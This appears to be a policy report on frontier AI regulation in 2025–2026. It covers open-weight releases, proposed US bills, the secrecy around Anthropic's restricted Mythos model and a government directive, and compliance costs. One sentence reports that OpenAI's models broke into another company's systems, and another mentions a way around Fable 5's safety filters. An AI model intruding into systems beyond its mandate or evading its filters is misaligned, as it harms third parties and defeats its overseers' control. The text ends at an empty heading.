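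The EU's AI Act partly exempts open models. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence need not prepare technical documentation for regulators and customers, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Models that pose "systemic risk" lose the exemption. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B would exceed this threshold, which is a tenth of California's. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

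The European Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, and a recall of open weights would fail for the same reason as a shutdown. Researchers have more protection. The Act does not apply to models that exist solely for scientific research. Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which very few university projects would do.

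### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

The most serious threat to open weights in the United States came from officials worried about China. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four attempts in 2025 to discourage or block Chinese models:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their models without a licence.
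- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an official warning about Chinese laboratories.
- The White House considered an order making American companies that hosted Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models.

Officials who opposed regulation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Discussion of a ban resumed, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign developers that copied American models through distillation.

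Twenty-five companies, investors and nonprofits answered on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute.

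Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 200 signatories, including Amazon and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, but not Anthropic. Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face signed immediately. OpenAI and Google joined after people commented on their absence.

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts that the signers' motives were as lofty as their language. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and would gain new customers as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend on it less. Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, wanted cheaper ones. OpenAI had recently had to work closely with the government before releasing a model, and may have feared further intervention. The security companies that signed, such as CrowdStrike, use AI in what they sell. These interests explain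 why so many companies signed, but the letter's claims about security could still be true.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July. In his post, Anthropic opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

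1. Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.
2. Deter large-scale distillation of American models.
3. Require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

He also rejected the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He wanted to settle the question by testing, and endorsed proposals that would exempt less capable models developed by universities and start-ups.

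In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, published on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) argued that Anthropic wanted to ban "everything that makes them good". He noted that the company had released no open-weight models. He compared distillation to learning by observation, and found it hard to accept complaints about it from companies that had trained on other people's work. Anthropic itself had paid a large settlement over pirated books. He also doubted that Moonshot could have distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, as some claimed, because Fable had been available so briefly.

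Masnick's charge is partly fair. Amodei's first two measures would make Chinese open models worse without forbidding anyone to use them, and a compulsory test would effectively ban any open model that failed it. But the test would also apply to Anthropic's own models. The two sides disagreed less about distillation than they appeared to, since the letter's signers also wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying.

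The administration did not impose a ban that summer. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the review framework it completed in August exempts open-weight models from American companies. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check its terms. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the supposedly voluntary reviews licensing in practice. If that is right, the burden fell on developers of closed models, whereas open developers had feared in 2024 that it would fall on them.

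#### Motives for a ban

Forlini reports that officials wanted to prevent a crippling cyberattack and preserve America's lead. Axios also reports concern about hidden backdoors, and Bessent spoke of theft. A large enough cyberattack would count as a catastrophe under most state laws, so fear of catastrophe may have played some part.

These proposals singled out Chinese models, and the August framework exempted American ones. A policy aimed at dangerous capabilities would cover any sufficiently capable model, wherever its developer was based. Rivalry with China and ordinary cybersecurity therefore explain the proposals better than concern about catastrophic risk does. Anthropic, the company most associated with warnings of catastrophe, opposed the ban, arguing that it would not reduce the risk.

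### Whether open weights could comply with the new federal bills

Congress has taken up several bills that would let the government stop a frontier model. A 2025 bill, which Congress did not pass, would have gone furthest on open weights. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would have prohibited any deployment, explicitly including open-source release, unless the developer took part in an Energy Department testing programme, and would have imposed fines of at least $1 million a day.

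*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three bills under discussion in early December. The table adds a Senate draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described that draft in September, before its negotiators had published any text.

| Bill | Approval before release | Power to stop a model |
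|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No in the July text | Yes, by emergency order |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | No general licence, but the government tests models against its own standards | Yes, the commerce secretary could block a release |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Yes, for advanced models | Yes, by refusing approval |
| Senate duty-of-care draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Undecided | Yes, for certain models, with a right to go to court |

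The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed on open weights, though its sponsor has since revised it. Under that text, deployment includes making a model available for "use, modification, copying", so publishing weights counts as deployment. If a company already sells access to a model, publishing the weights later may also be a "substantial modification", which would require a new transparency report. An open developer could meet either requirement by completing the paperwork before release.

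Emergency orders would be harder to apply to open-weight models. The commerce secretary could suspend a developer's deployment of a model for 45 days on a preliminary determination, or for a renewable 90 days on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer could comply by taking down the download page, but copies already in circulation would remain, so compliance might not reduce the risk. Another clause would benefit the developer by making this procedure the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

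The bill also contains a limited marginal-risk test. It excludes danger from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Suppose Kimi K3 and a new American model gave the same dangerous instructions, which no website or textbook contained. Under the test that Kapoor and Narayanan favour, the American release would add little risk, but the bill would not let the developer cite Kimi K3 in its defence.

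For universities, the main uncertainty is about modified models. The July text counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold. A court could read this as covering a laboratory that downloaded a frontier model, fine-tuned it for a few thousand dollars and published the result, though the sponsors probably did not intend that. The laboratory would still avoid the heavier duties, which begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. A federal statute drafted by the policy writer Dean Ball makes whoever fine-tunes a model the developer of the modified version. That protects the original company, but a university would need a clear exemption for small changes.

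Under the MONITOR Act, a developer of open-weight models could apply for approval like any other developer, and its chances would depend on what the evaluators tested. A closed model may pass because its filters block dangerous requests, but evaluators of an open-weight model would have to assume that someone will remove the filters. That assumption is reasonable, but it could lead evaluators to approve a closed model and reject an equally capable open one.

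The SAFE AI Act raises a different problem because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a hospital modified an open model and deployed it as an agent that then damaged a supplier's computers, the original developer would want to know whether it was liable. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency powers as "targeted" and invites comments on the text, so the sponsors still had time to set a limit.

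The shutdown duty has also returned. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut those systems down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Developers of open-weight models could comply only if the duty covered just the copies they control, as it did in the amended SB 1047.

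A ban on release might also face a constitutional challenge. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats it as a prior restraint, an official ban on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. It also concludes that the First Amendment probably does not protect the weights themselves, so the outcome of a lawsuit is hard to predict. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights instead. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

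### Open releases since 2024

Developers in the United States, Europe and China kept releasing open-weight models after the fight over SB 1047. The table lists seven prominent releases. Most of its estimates of training compute use a standard approximation, which multiplies the number of parameters a model uses at a time by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text, and then by six. The estimate for gpt-oss-120b comes from the chip-hours OpenAI reported.

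| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI, United States | March 2025 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, United States | August 2025 | 3 × 10^24 |
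| Apertus 70B | EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral, France | December 2025 | – |

Two of these developers are relevant to the prediction about research. The Allen Institute, a nonprofit, published its training data and code along with the weights. Two public universities developed Apertus and designed it to comply with the EU's AI Act.

The list is limited evidence that safety laws are harmless, because all six models with an estimate fall below California's threshold, five of them by a factor of more than ten. SB 53, which took effect only in January 2026, would not have applied to them even if it had been in force. A better test will come when an American company has to decide whether to publish the weights of a model trained with well over 10^26 operations.

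There appears to be no documented case of a developer or university withholding a model because of a law aimed at catastrophic risk. The closest cases were voluntary decisions. OpenAI postponed its open models in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, noted that it could not take the weights back after release. No law required the tests, and OpenAI released the models within weeks. Mark Zuckerberg wrote the same month that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced as AI approached superintelligence, but Meta also had commercial reasons to keep its best work private.

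Meta withheld some open models because of regulation. In 2024 it refused to license its new image-processing Llama models to companies based in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The main dispute was over whether privacy law allowed Meta to train on Europeans' personal data. European developers lost access to useful models, but rules aimed at catastrophic risk were not the main cause.

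A laboratory that drops a project on legal advice has little reason to announce it, so such cases are easy to miss. The shift towards China is more visible, and by October 2026 the Manhattan Institute was describing Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights. No American law had forbidden American companies to release free, adaptable models. Masnick attributes the Chinese laboratories' rise to commercial strategy, because such models win users from American companies that charge for access.

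American policy may have helped the Chinese developers in another way. In an August letter published by Senator Warner (2026), senators told the administration that its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave buyers more reason to choose Chinese open models. Forlini notes that two months earlier, the government had effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. A business that had built its software on Fable would have had good reason to prefer a model that nobody could withdraw.

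## Secrecy and restricted access to models and findings

The order that took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 was a private letter to Anthropic, and the government did not publish it. Critics say that fear of catastrophe encourages this sort of secrecy, which leaves outsiders unable to check claims of danger and gives a few insiders an advantage. The complaint covers four practices:

- A developer withholds a model when it offers the model only to chosen customers, or to nobody. Other researchers cannot test how dangerous it is, and the chosen customers get a tool that their competitors lack.
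- A developer withholds a finding when it keeps a research result private, such as a flaw in software that millions of people use. Nobody else can verify the result, and the developer can protect its own systems first.
- A developer makes a confidential report when it tells officials about its models but not the public. Voters cannot judge whether the officials responded sensibly, and the developer gets a private hearing from its regulator.
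- A government runs classified tests when it keeps its methods or results secret. Scientists without a security clearance cannot point out mistakes, and companies that work closely with the testers learn more about the standard than newcomers do.

Security researchers also routinely withhold details of a software flaw until its maker has fixed it, because publishing sooner would mostly help attackers. So it matters whether the secrecy about AI is temporary, and whether anyone independent can check the claims in the meantime.

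### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic warns that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" if such abilities spread. No law required Anthropic to withhold the model, so the restriction was the company's own policy, motivated by catastrophic risk.

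Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave organisations access to Mythos so they could find flaws in their software before attackers did. It named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. On 2 June it announced about 150 more members, and by then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

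Anthropic published details of a few flaws that developers had already fixed, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many unfixed flaws, it published only a hash of the details. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company had them in April. Until then, nobody can tell from the hash how serious a flaw is.

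Some readers doubted the whole account. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should read release documents as advertising for customers and investors, and calling a product too dangerous to sell can be good publicity. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, was just as good at finding bugs and writing programs to exploit them. But the restriction also had independent defenders, including Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote in the blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that it sounded necessary.

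The most thorough outside review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results for an earlier version of Mythos, or at benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

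Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In April, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Glasswing had also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and that releasing them widely would force everyone to patch software much faster.

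That conclusion supports Anthropic's decision, but it appeared on 11 June, two days after the company had released a similar model to the public. The best earlier check came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with access to the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In April, anyone who trusted neither Anthropic nor the British government had little evidence to rely on.

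The partners gained an advantage, since JPMorganChase could scan its own code with Mythos and a small bank could not. But some of the repaired software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, runs on most of the world's servers, so the small bank benefited from those repairs too.

The June release was one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 has filters that send some requests to a weaker model, including requests about hacking and most requests about biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 lacks the hacking filters, and Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing partners. The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class, but its most dangerous abilities remained restricted. Fable 5's filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though a biologist would have encountered them constantly. Anthropic promised a small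 number of life scientists a version without the biology filters, and in October it let security professionals apply for three levels of access.

### Classified tests before release

Trump signed the order behind the voluntary review of unreleased models on 2 June. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this procedure:

1. Officials develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities.
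2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, decides which models are capable enough for review.
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. Developers and officials choose those partners together.

A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

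The tests under the published order are not public. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and the order does not require them to tell the public which models they tested or what they found. Hess reported that the White House also did not plan to publish the detailed framework that followed in August.

There are good reasons to classify the tests themselves. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker might learn what to ask for. Keeping the list of reviewed models secret is harder to defend, because publishing it could help customers without giving attackers much they could use.

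The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already testing unreleased models under voluntary agreements, in a programme that began under Biden. The order put an intelligence agency in charge of deciding which models to cover, and that agency publishes much less about its work than a standards body does.

The order also rules out using this review as a basis for compulsory licensing. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he considers the government's recent conduct smart and proactive. He names neither the models nor his sources. If he is right, this is the skeptics'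 best example, because officials have been blocking models under a review the public believes is voluntary, and outsiders cannot ask whether they had good reason.

### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after Trump's order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement came in an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, calls the Anthropic requirement the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

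Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's filters, and it later traced this knowledge to a report by Amazon researchers. It objected that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government had given no account that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

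The secrecy also left the motive for the directive uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* mentions speculation that officials were singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply chain risk. It suggests the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and how companies should address it.

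Foreign researchers in the United States faced the same ban as those abroad. LBC reported that Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House official, warned people to expect to have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised that a business might break the rules if a foreign contractor reached a controlled model through one of the business's own tools. A strict ban would also have disrupted American research. IoT M2M Council's *US weaponises AI IoT Cybersecurity Testing* cites data showing that virtually every elite American AI team has foreigners in senior roles.

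Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality and switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). These were American organisations, so foreigners were worse off for a few days. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

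The interruption lasted less than three weeks and probably did little long-term damage to research. But foreign researchers, like businesses that had built on Fable, now have a reason to avoid depending on American models.

The episode also led to more confidential reporting to officials. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give them earlier access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about serious ways to bypass its filters, and send them its misuse reports before publication. It also asked that the rules on government involvement be transparent and apply equally to every frontier developer.

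### Weaknesses in encryption

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google were telling the NSA that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. VandeHei reports that this alarmed the agency, and that the administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. He could not establish whether all the companies agreed.

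The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December from two official notices that seemed to conflict. In one, the NSA called them "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information; in the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat (The Rupture Brief, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the warnings rattled markets.

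Three days later the two companies confirmed in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or exact dates, and they did not announce a pause.

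Outsiders had been unable to tell whether the laboratories were withholding cryptographic breakthroughs. On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, a mathematician's blog post (Cook, 2026), offered a reason to suspect that they were not. A week later, the laboratories confirmed that they had found weaknesses.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT and co-founder of Duality Technologies, objected to slowing the research. She argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger, and that adversaries could make similar discoveries even if legitimate researchers slowed down. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in defence of their own research. But her argument is also a reason not to keep the findings private for long, because other cryptographers cannot test or build on work they have not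 seen.

Withholding the methods is easier to justify than withholding the names of the affected systems. A hospital can protect itself by moving to the newer standards without knowing how the attack works, but if it has 200 systems to move, it would help to know which to move first. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably know which systems are affected, and they have brought forward their own move by several years, to the first half of 2027. The Rupture Brief complains that knowledge of the internet's weak points is becoming the private property of two laboratories and the officials they consult. It notes that bitcoin's owners still don't know whether the findings affect the mathematics that protects their coins, so anyone who did know could trade on that knowledge.

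Ordinary software flaws stay secret until a patch is ready, but a patch can't fix a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption. The findings will remain dangerous until most of the world has changed its encryption, which could take years. The companies have set no date for publishing them.

### What outsiders knew in 2023 and in 2026

Laws aimed at catastrophic risk have also forced companies to disclose more. California now requires developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, which no American law did in 2023. Some information still goes only to officials. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, although a state office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

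| Subject | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How developers built the leading models | OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training data | Anthropic withheld the same facts about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| How developers manage catastrophic risks | A few voluntary policies | Published frameworks, compulsory for large developers in California |
| How dangerous the models are | Mostly developers' own reports | Developers' reports and more published tests by outsiders |
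| Who could use the leading models | Anyone could pay to use GPT-4 | Anyone could pay to use Fable 5, but only approved users could get Mythos 5 |
| How the US government dealt with developers | A published order that required confidential reports | A published order, a private directive and an unpublished review framework |

Safety laws have done little to reveal how companies build their models. The newsletter *Behold Mythos!* lists the number of parameters, architecture, training data and methods of Anthropic's June models as undisclosed. California and the EU require summaries of training data, but neither makes companies publish a model's size or architecture. Companies would have competitive reasons to hide those details even if nobody feared a catastrophe.

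The companies' openness in 2023 is also easy to exaggerate. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not announce it until seven months later. Anthropic at least told the public about Mythos while withholding it, and let British testers publish their results.

Outsiders therefore knew more in 2026 about the dangers of frontier models and companies' plans for handling them, but less about what the US government was doing. State disclosure laws cannot fix that, because California can require Anthropic to publish a summary of its tests but cannot require the same of the NSA.

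## Predicted and observed costs of complying with frontier AI laws

California's disclosure law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, so there is now almost a year of evidence on its costs. Opponents had predicted that frontier AI laws would drive companies out of the state, burden start-ups and cost more than they were worth. Safety campaigners now complain that SB 53 is too weak, since it did not require OpenAI to report that its models broke into another company's systems in July.

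### What the laws require

SB 53 requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

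According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, large developers must also send California's emergency services office a summary every three months of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their models internally. But they can put the required disclosures in the safety documents they already publish with new models, which reduces the paperwork.

According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026. Unlike California's law, the amended act requires large developers to file a statement every two years naming their main owners and to pay a share of the state's cost of running the programme. A repeat violation can carry a $3 million penalty.

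Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires evaluation by an outside body. KPMG notes that the state's emergency management agency administers the law.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice and giving their safety frameworks to the AI Office, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Act's heavier duties begin at 10^25 training operations, and fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue.

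| Measure | Status | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yearly audit | 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Optional | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Optional | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
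| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Required | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Rules enforceable since August 2026 | Required, with two exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The EU's exceptions apply when a model is similar to one already considered safe, or when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

SB 1047 would have cost developers far more than any of the frontier AI laws that passed in the United States. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists the provisions that California dropped from SB 1047 when it wrote SB 53, including safety procedures before training begins, yearly audits, the ability to shut a model down, and fines set as a percentage of computing costs. SB 1047 also put duties on companies that rent out computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill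 too burdensome.

### What opponents predicted

Most predictions about SB 1047 concerned companies' behavior rather than their spending. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, but he did not estimate how many. Other critics called the bill's shutdown requirement technically infeasible, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

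Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he feared it would stymie innovation by California's leading AI companies, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). His other objection, that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", was not about cost. Because of the veto, nobody can check whether companies would have left California. SB 53 is a poor test of this because it lacks the provisions that critics thought would drive companies away.

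The next predictions came while SB 53 was before the legislature. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), who both work for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, would impose costs on other states that far outweighed the local benefits. They argued on the constitutional ground that states may not burden interstate commerce excessively, which does not require a dollar estimate of the burden. Testing their claim as a forecast would require knowing what each company spent and what the public gained.

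Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, warned that small businesses faced "crushing compliance costs" from state laws such as those in Colorado, California and New York. That may be true of some state AI laws, but a law that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations hardly affects small businesses.

According to Fortune (2026), PerceptIn, a small start-up that built self-driving vehicles, spent more than $344,000 on compliance for each project, over twice its research and development costs, and later went out of business. Fortune blames differing state rules, and its examples concern hiring software and bias audits. PerceptIn had closed by the end of 2025, before any American frontier law took effect. By the article's count, states passed at least 145 AI laws in 2025, and only two, SB 53 and RAISE, were frontier laws.

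### Official estimates and estimates by language models

The only official estimate for a rule much like SB 53 is for the reporting duty that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 under Biden's order. The department expected compliance to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) divides this total among 15 companies and gets 333 hours each. If the rule covered only three companies, the same total would be about 1,670 hours each.

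The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency and that the rule would not have covered, guessed that each developer might spend between $570,000 and $815,500 a year.

Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, instead asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how long the work would take. They did this for the federal reporting rule and two sets of Californian privacy rules, one on assessing risks to personal information and the other on automated decisions. The table gives the hours each business would need in the first year.

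| Rule | Official estimate | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting on large models | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |
| Privacy: risk assessments | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| Privacy: automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |

Rinehart concludes that officials systematically underestimate the burden of compliance. Claude's and Grok's privacy estimates fit that conclusion. The estimates for the federal rule hardly fit it, since ChatGPT's was lower than the official figure, Grok's was 14% higher, and only Claude's was much higher. None of the three models had timesheets from companies that had done the work, and their estimates may reflect complaints about red tape in their training data. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and presents the exercise as a first test.

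He has better evidence that official figures are unreliable. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Because the errors run in both directions, they are a reason to distrust the 5,000 hours but not to assume that the true figure is higher.

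Even the high estimates are small sums for a frontier developer. At $100.61 an hour, the rate California's study of its privacy rules used for lawyers, 333 hours cost about $34,000 and 1,140 hours about $115,000. Complying with SB 53 would probably cost more, because a safety framework takes more work than a quarterly survey.

Rinehart's largest cost estimates are for the privacy rules, so they do not measure the cost of frontier regulation. He puts the cost of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years using California's own estimates, and at $47 billion to $74 billion using estimates from Claude and Grok. The rules could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses.

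California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) also estimated the effects of a proposed ballot measure much harsher than SB 53. The measure would create a commission that could delay increases in AI capability and fine companies up to 20% of their Californian revenue. Executives could also face prison. The office expected the measure to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, which the companies would generally cover through fees and penalties. It called it "uncertain" whether companies would change their investment or research in response, and did not predict that they would leave the state.

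### Ten staff-years at companies of different sizes

Suppose a developer needs ten full-time staff to write its framework, assess its models, file reports and check compliance. At $400,000 each, including salary and overheads, they would cost $4 million a year. These figures are invented and probably overstate the cost of complying with SB 53.

| Annual revenue | $4 million as a share of revenue |
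|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.008% |
| $500 million | 0.8% |
| $20 million | 20% |
| $2 million | 200% |

A very large company would probably need more people for compliance, since it has more models and more staff using them. But if its costs were ten times as high, they would be only 0.08% of its revenue. Compliance therefore costs smaller companies a larger share of their revenue, and without the revenue test it could ruin a firm with $2 million in sales.

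If legislators removed the revenue test, the compute threshold would still exempt most small firms, because a run of 10^26 operations cost about $390 million at 2024 rental prices. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could still cross it. California's present law would require transparency reports and incident reports from such a firm, but no framework. If the reports took one person half a year, they would cost $200,000. Revenue is a misleading measure of what this kind of firm can afford, since $200,000 would be 10% of revenue for a firm with $2 million in sales but only 0.05% of what it had just spent on training.

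The revenue test also makes compliance costs jump at $500 million. A frontier developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on nearly all of the $4 million in compliance costs the following year, which is more than the $2 million in revenue it gained. A fast-growing company would barely notice the added cost, but a struggling one might.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The EU could fine the larger company $1.5 billion. Without large fines, the incentive to comply comes mostly from publicity and the fear of stricter laws.

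### What happened in 2026

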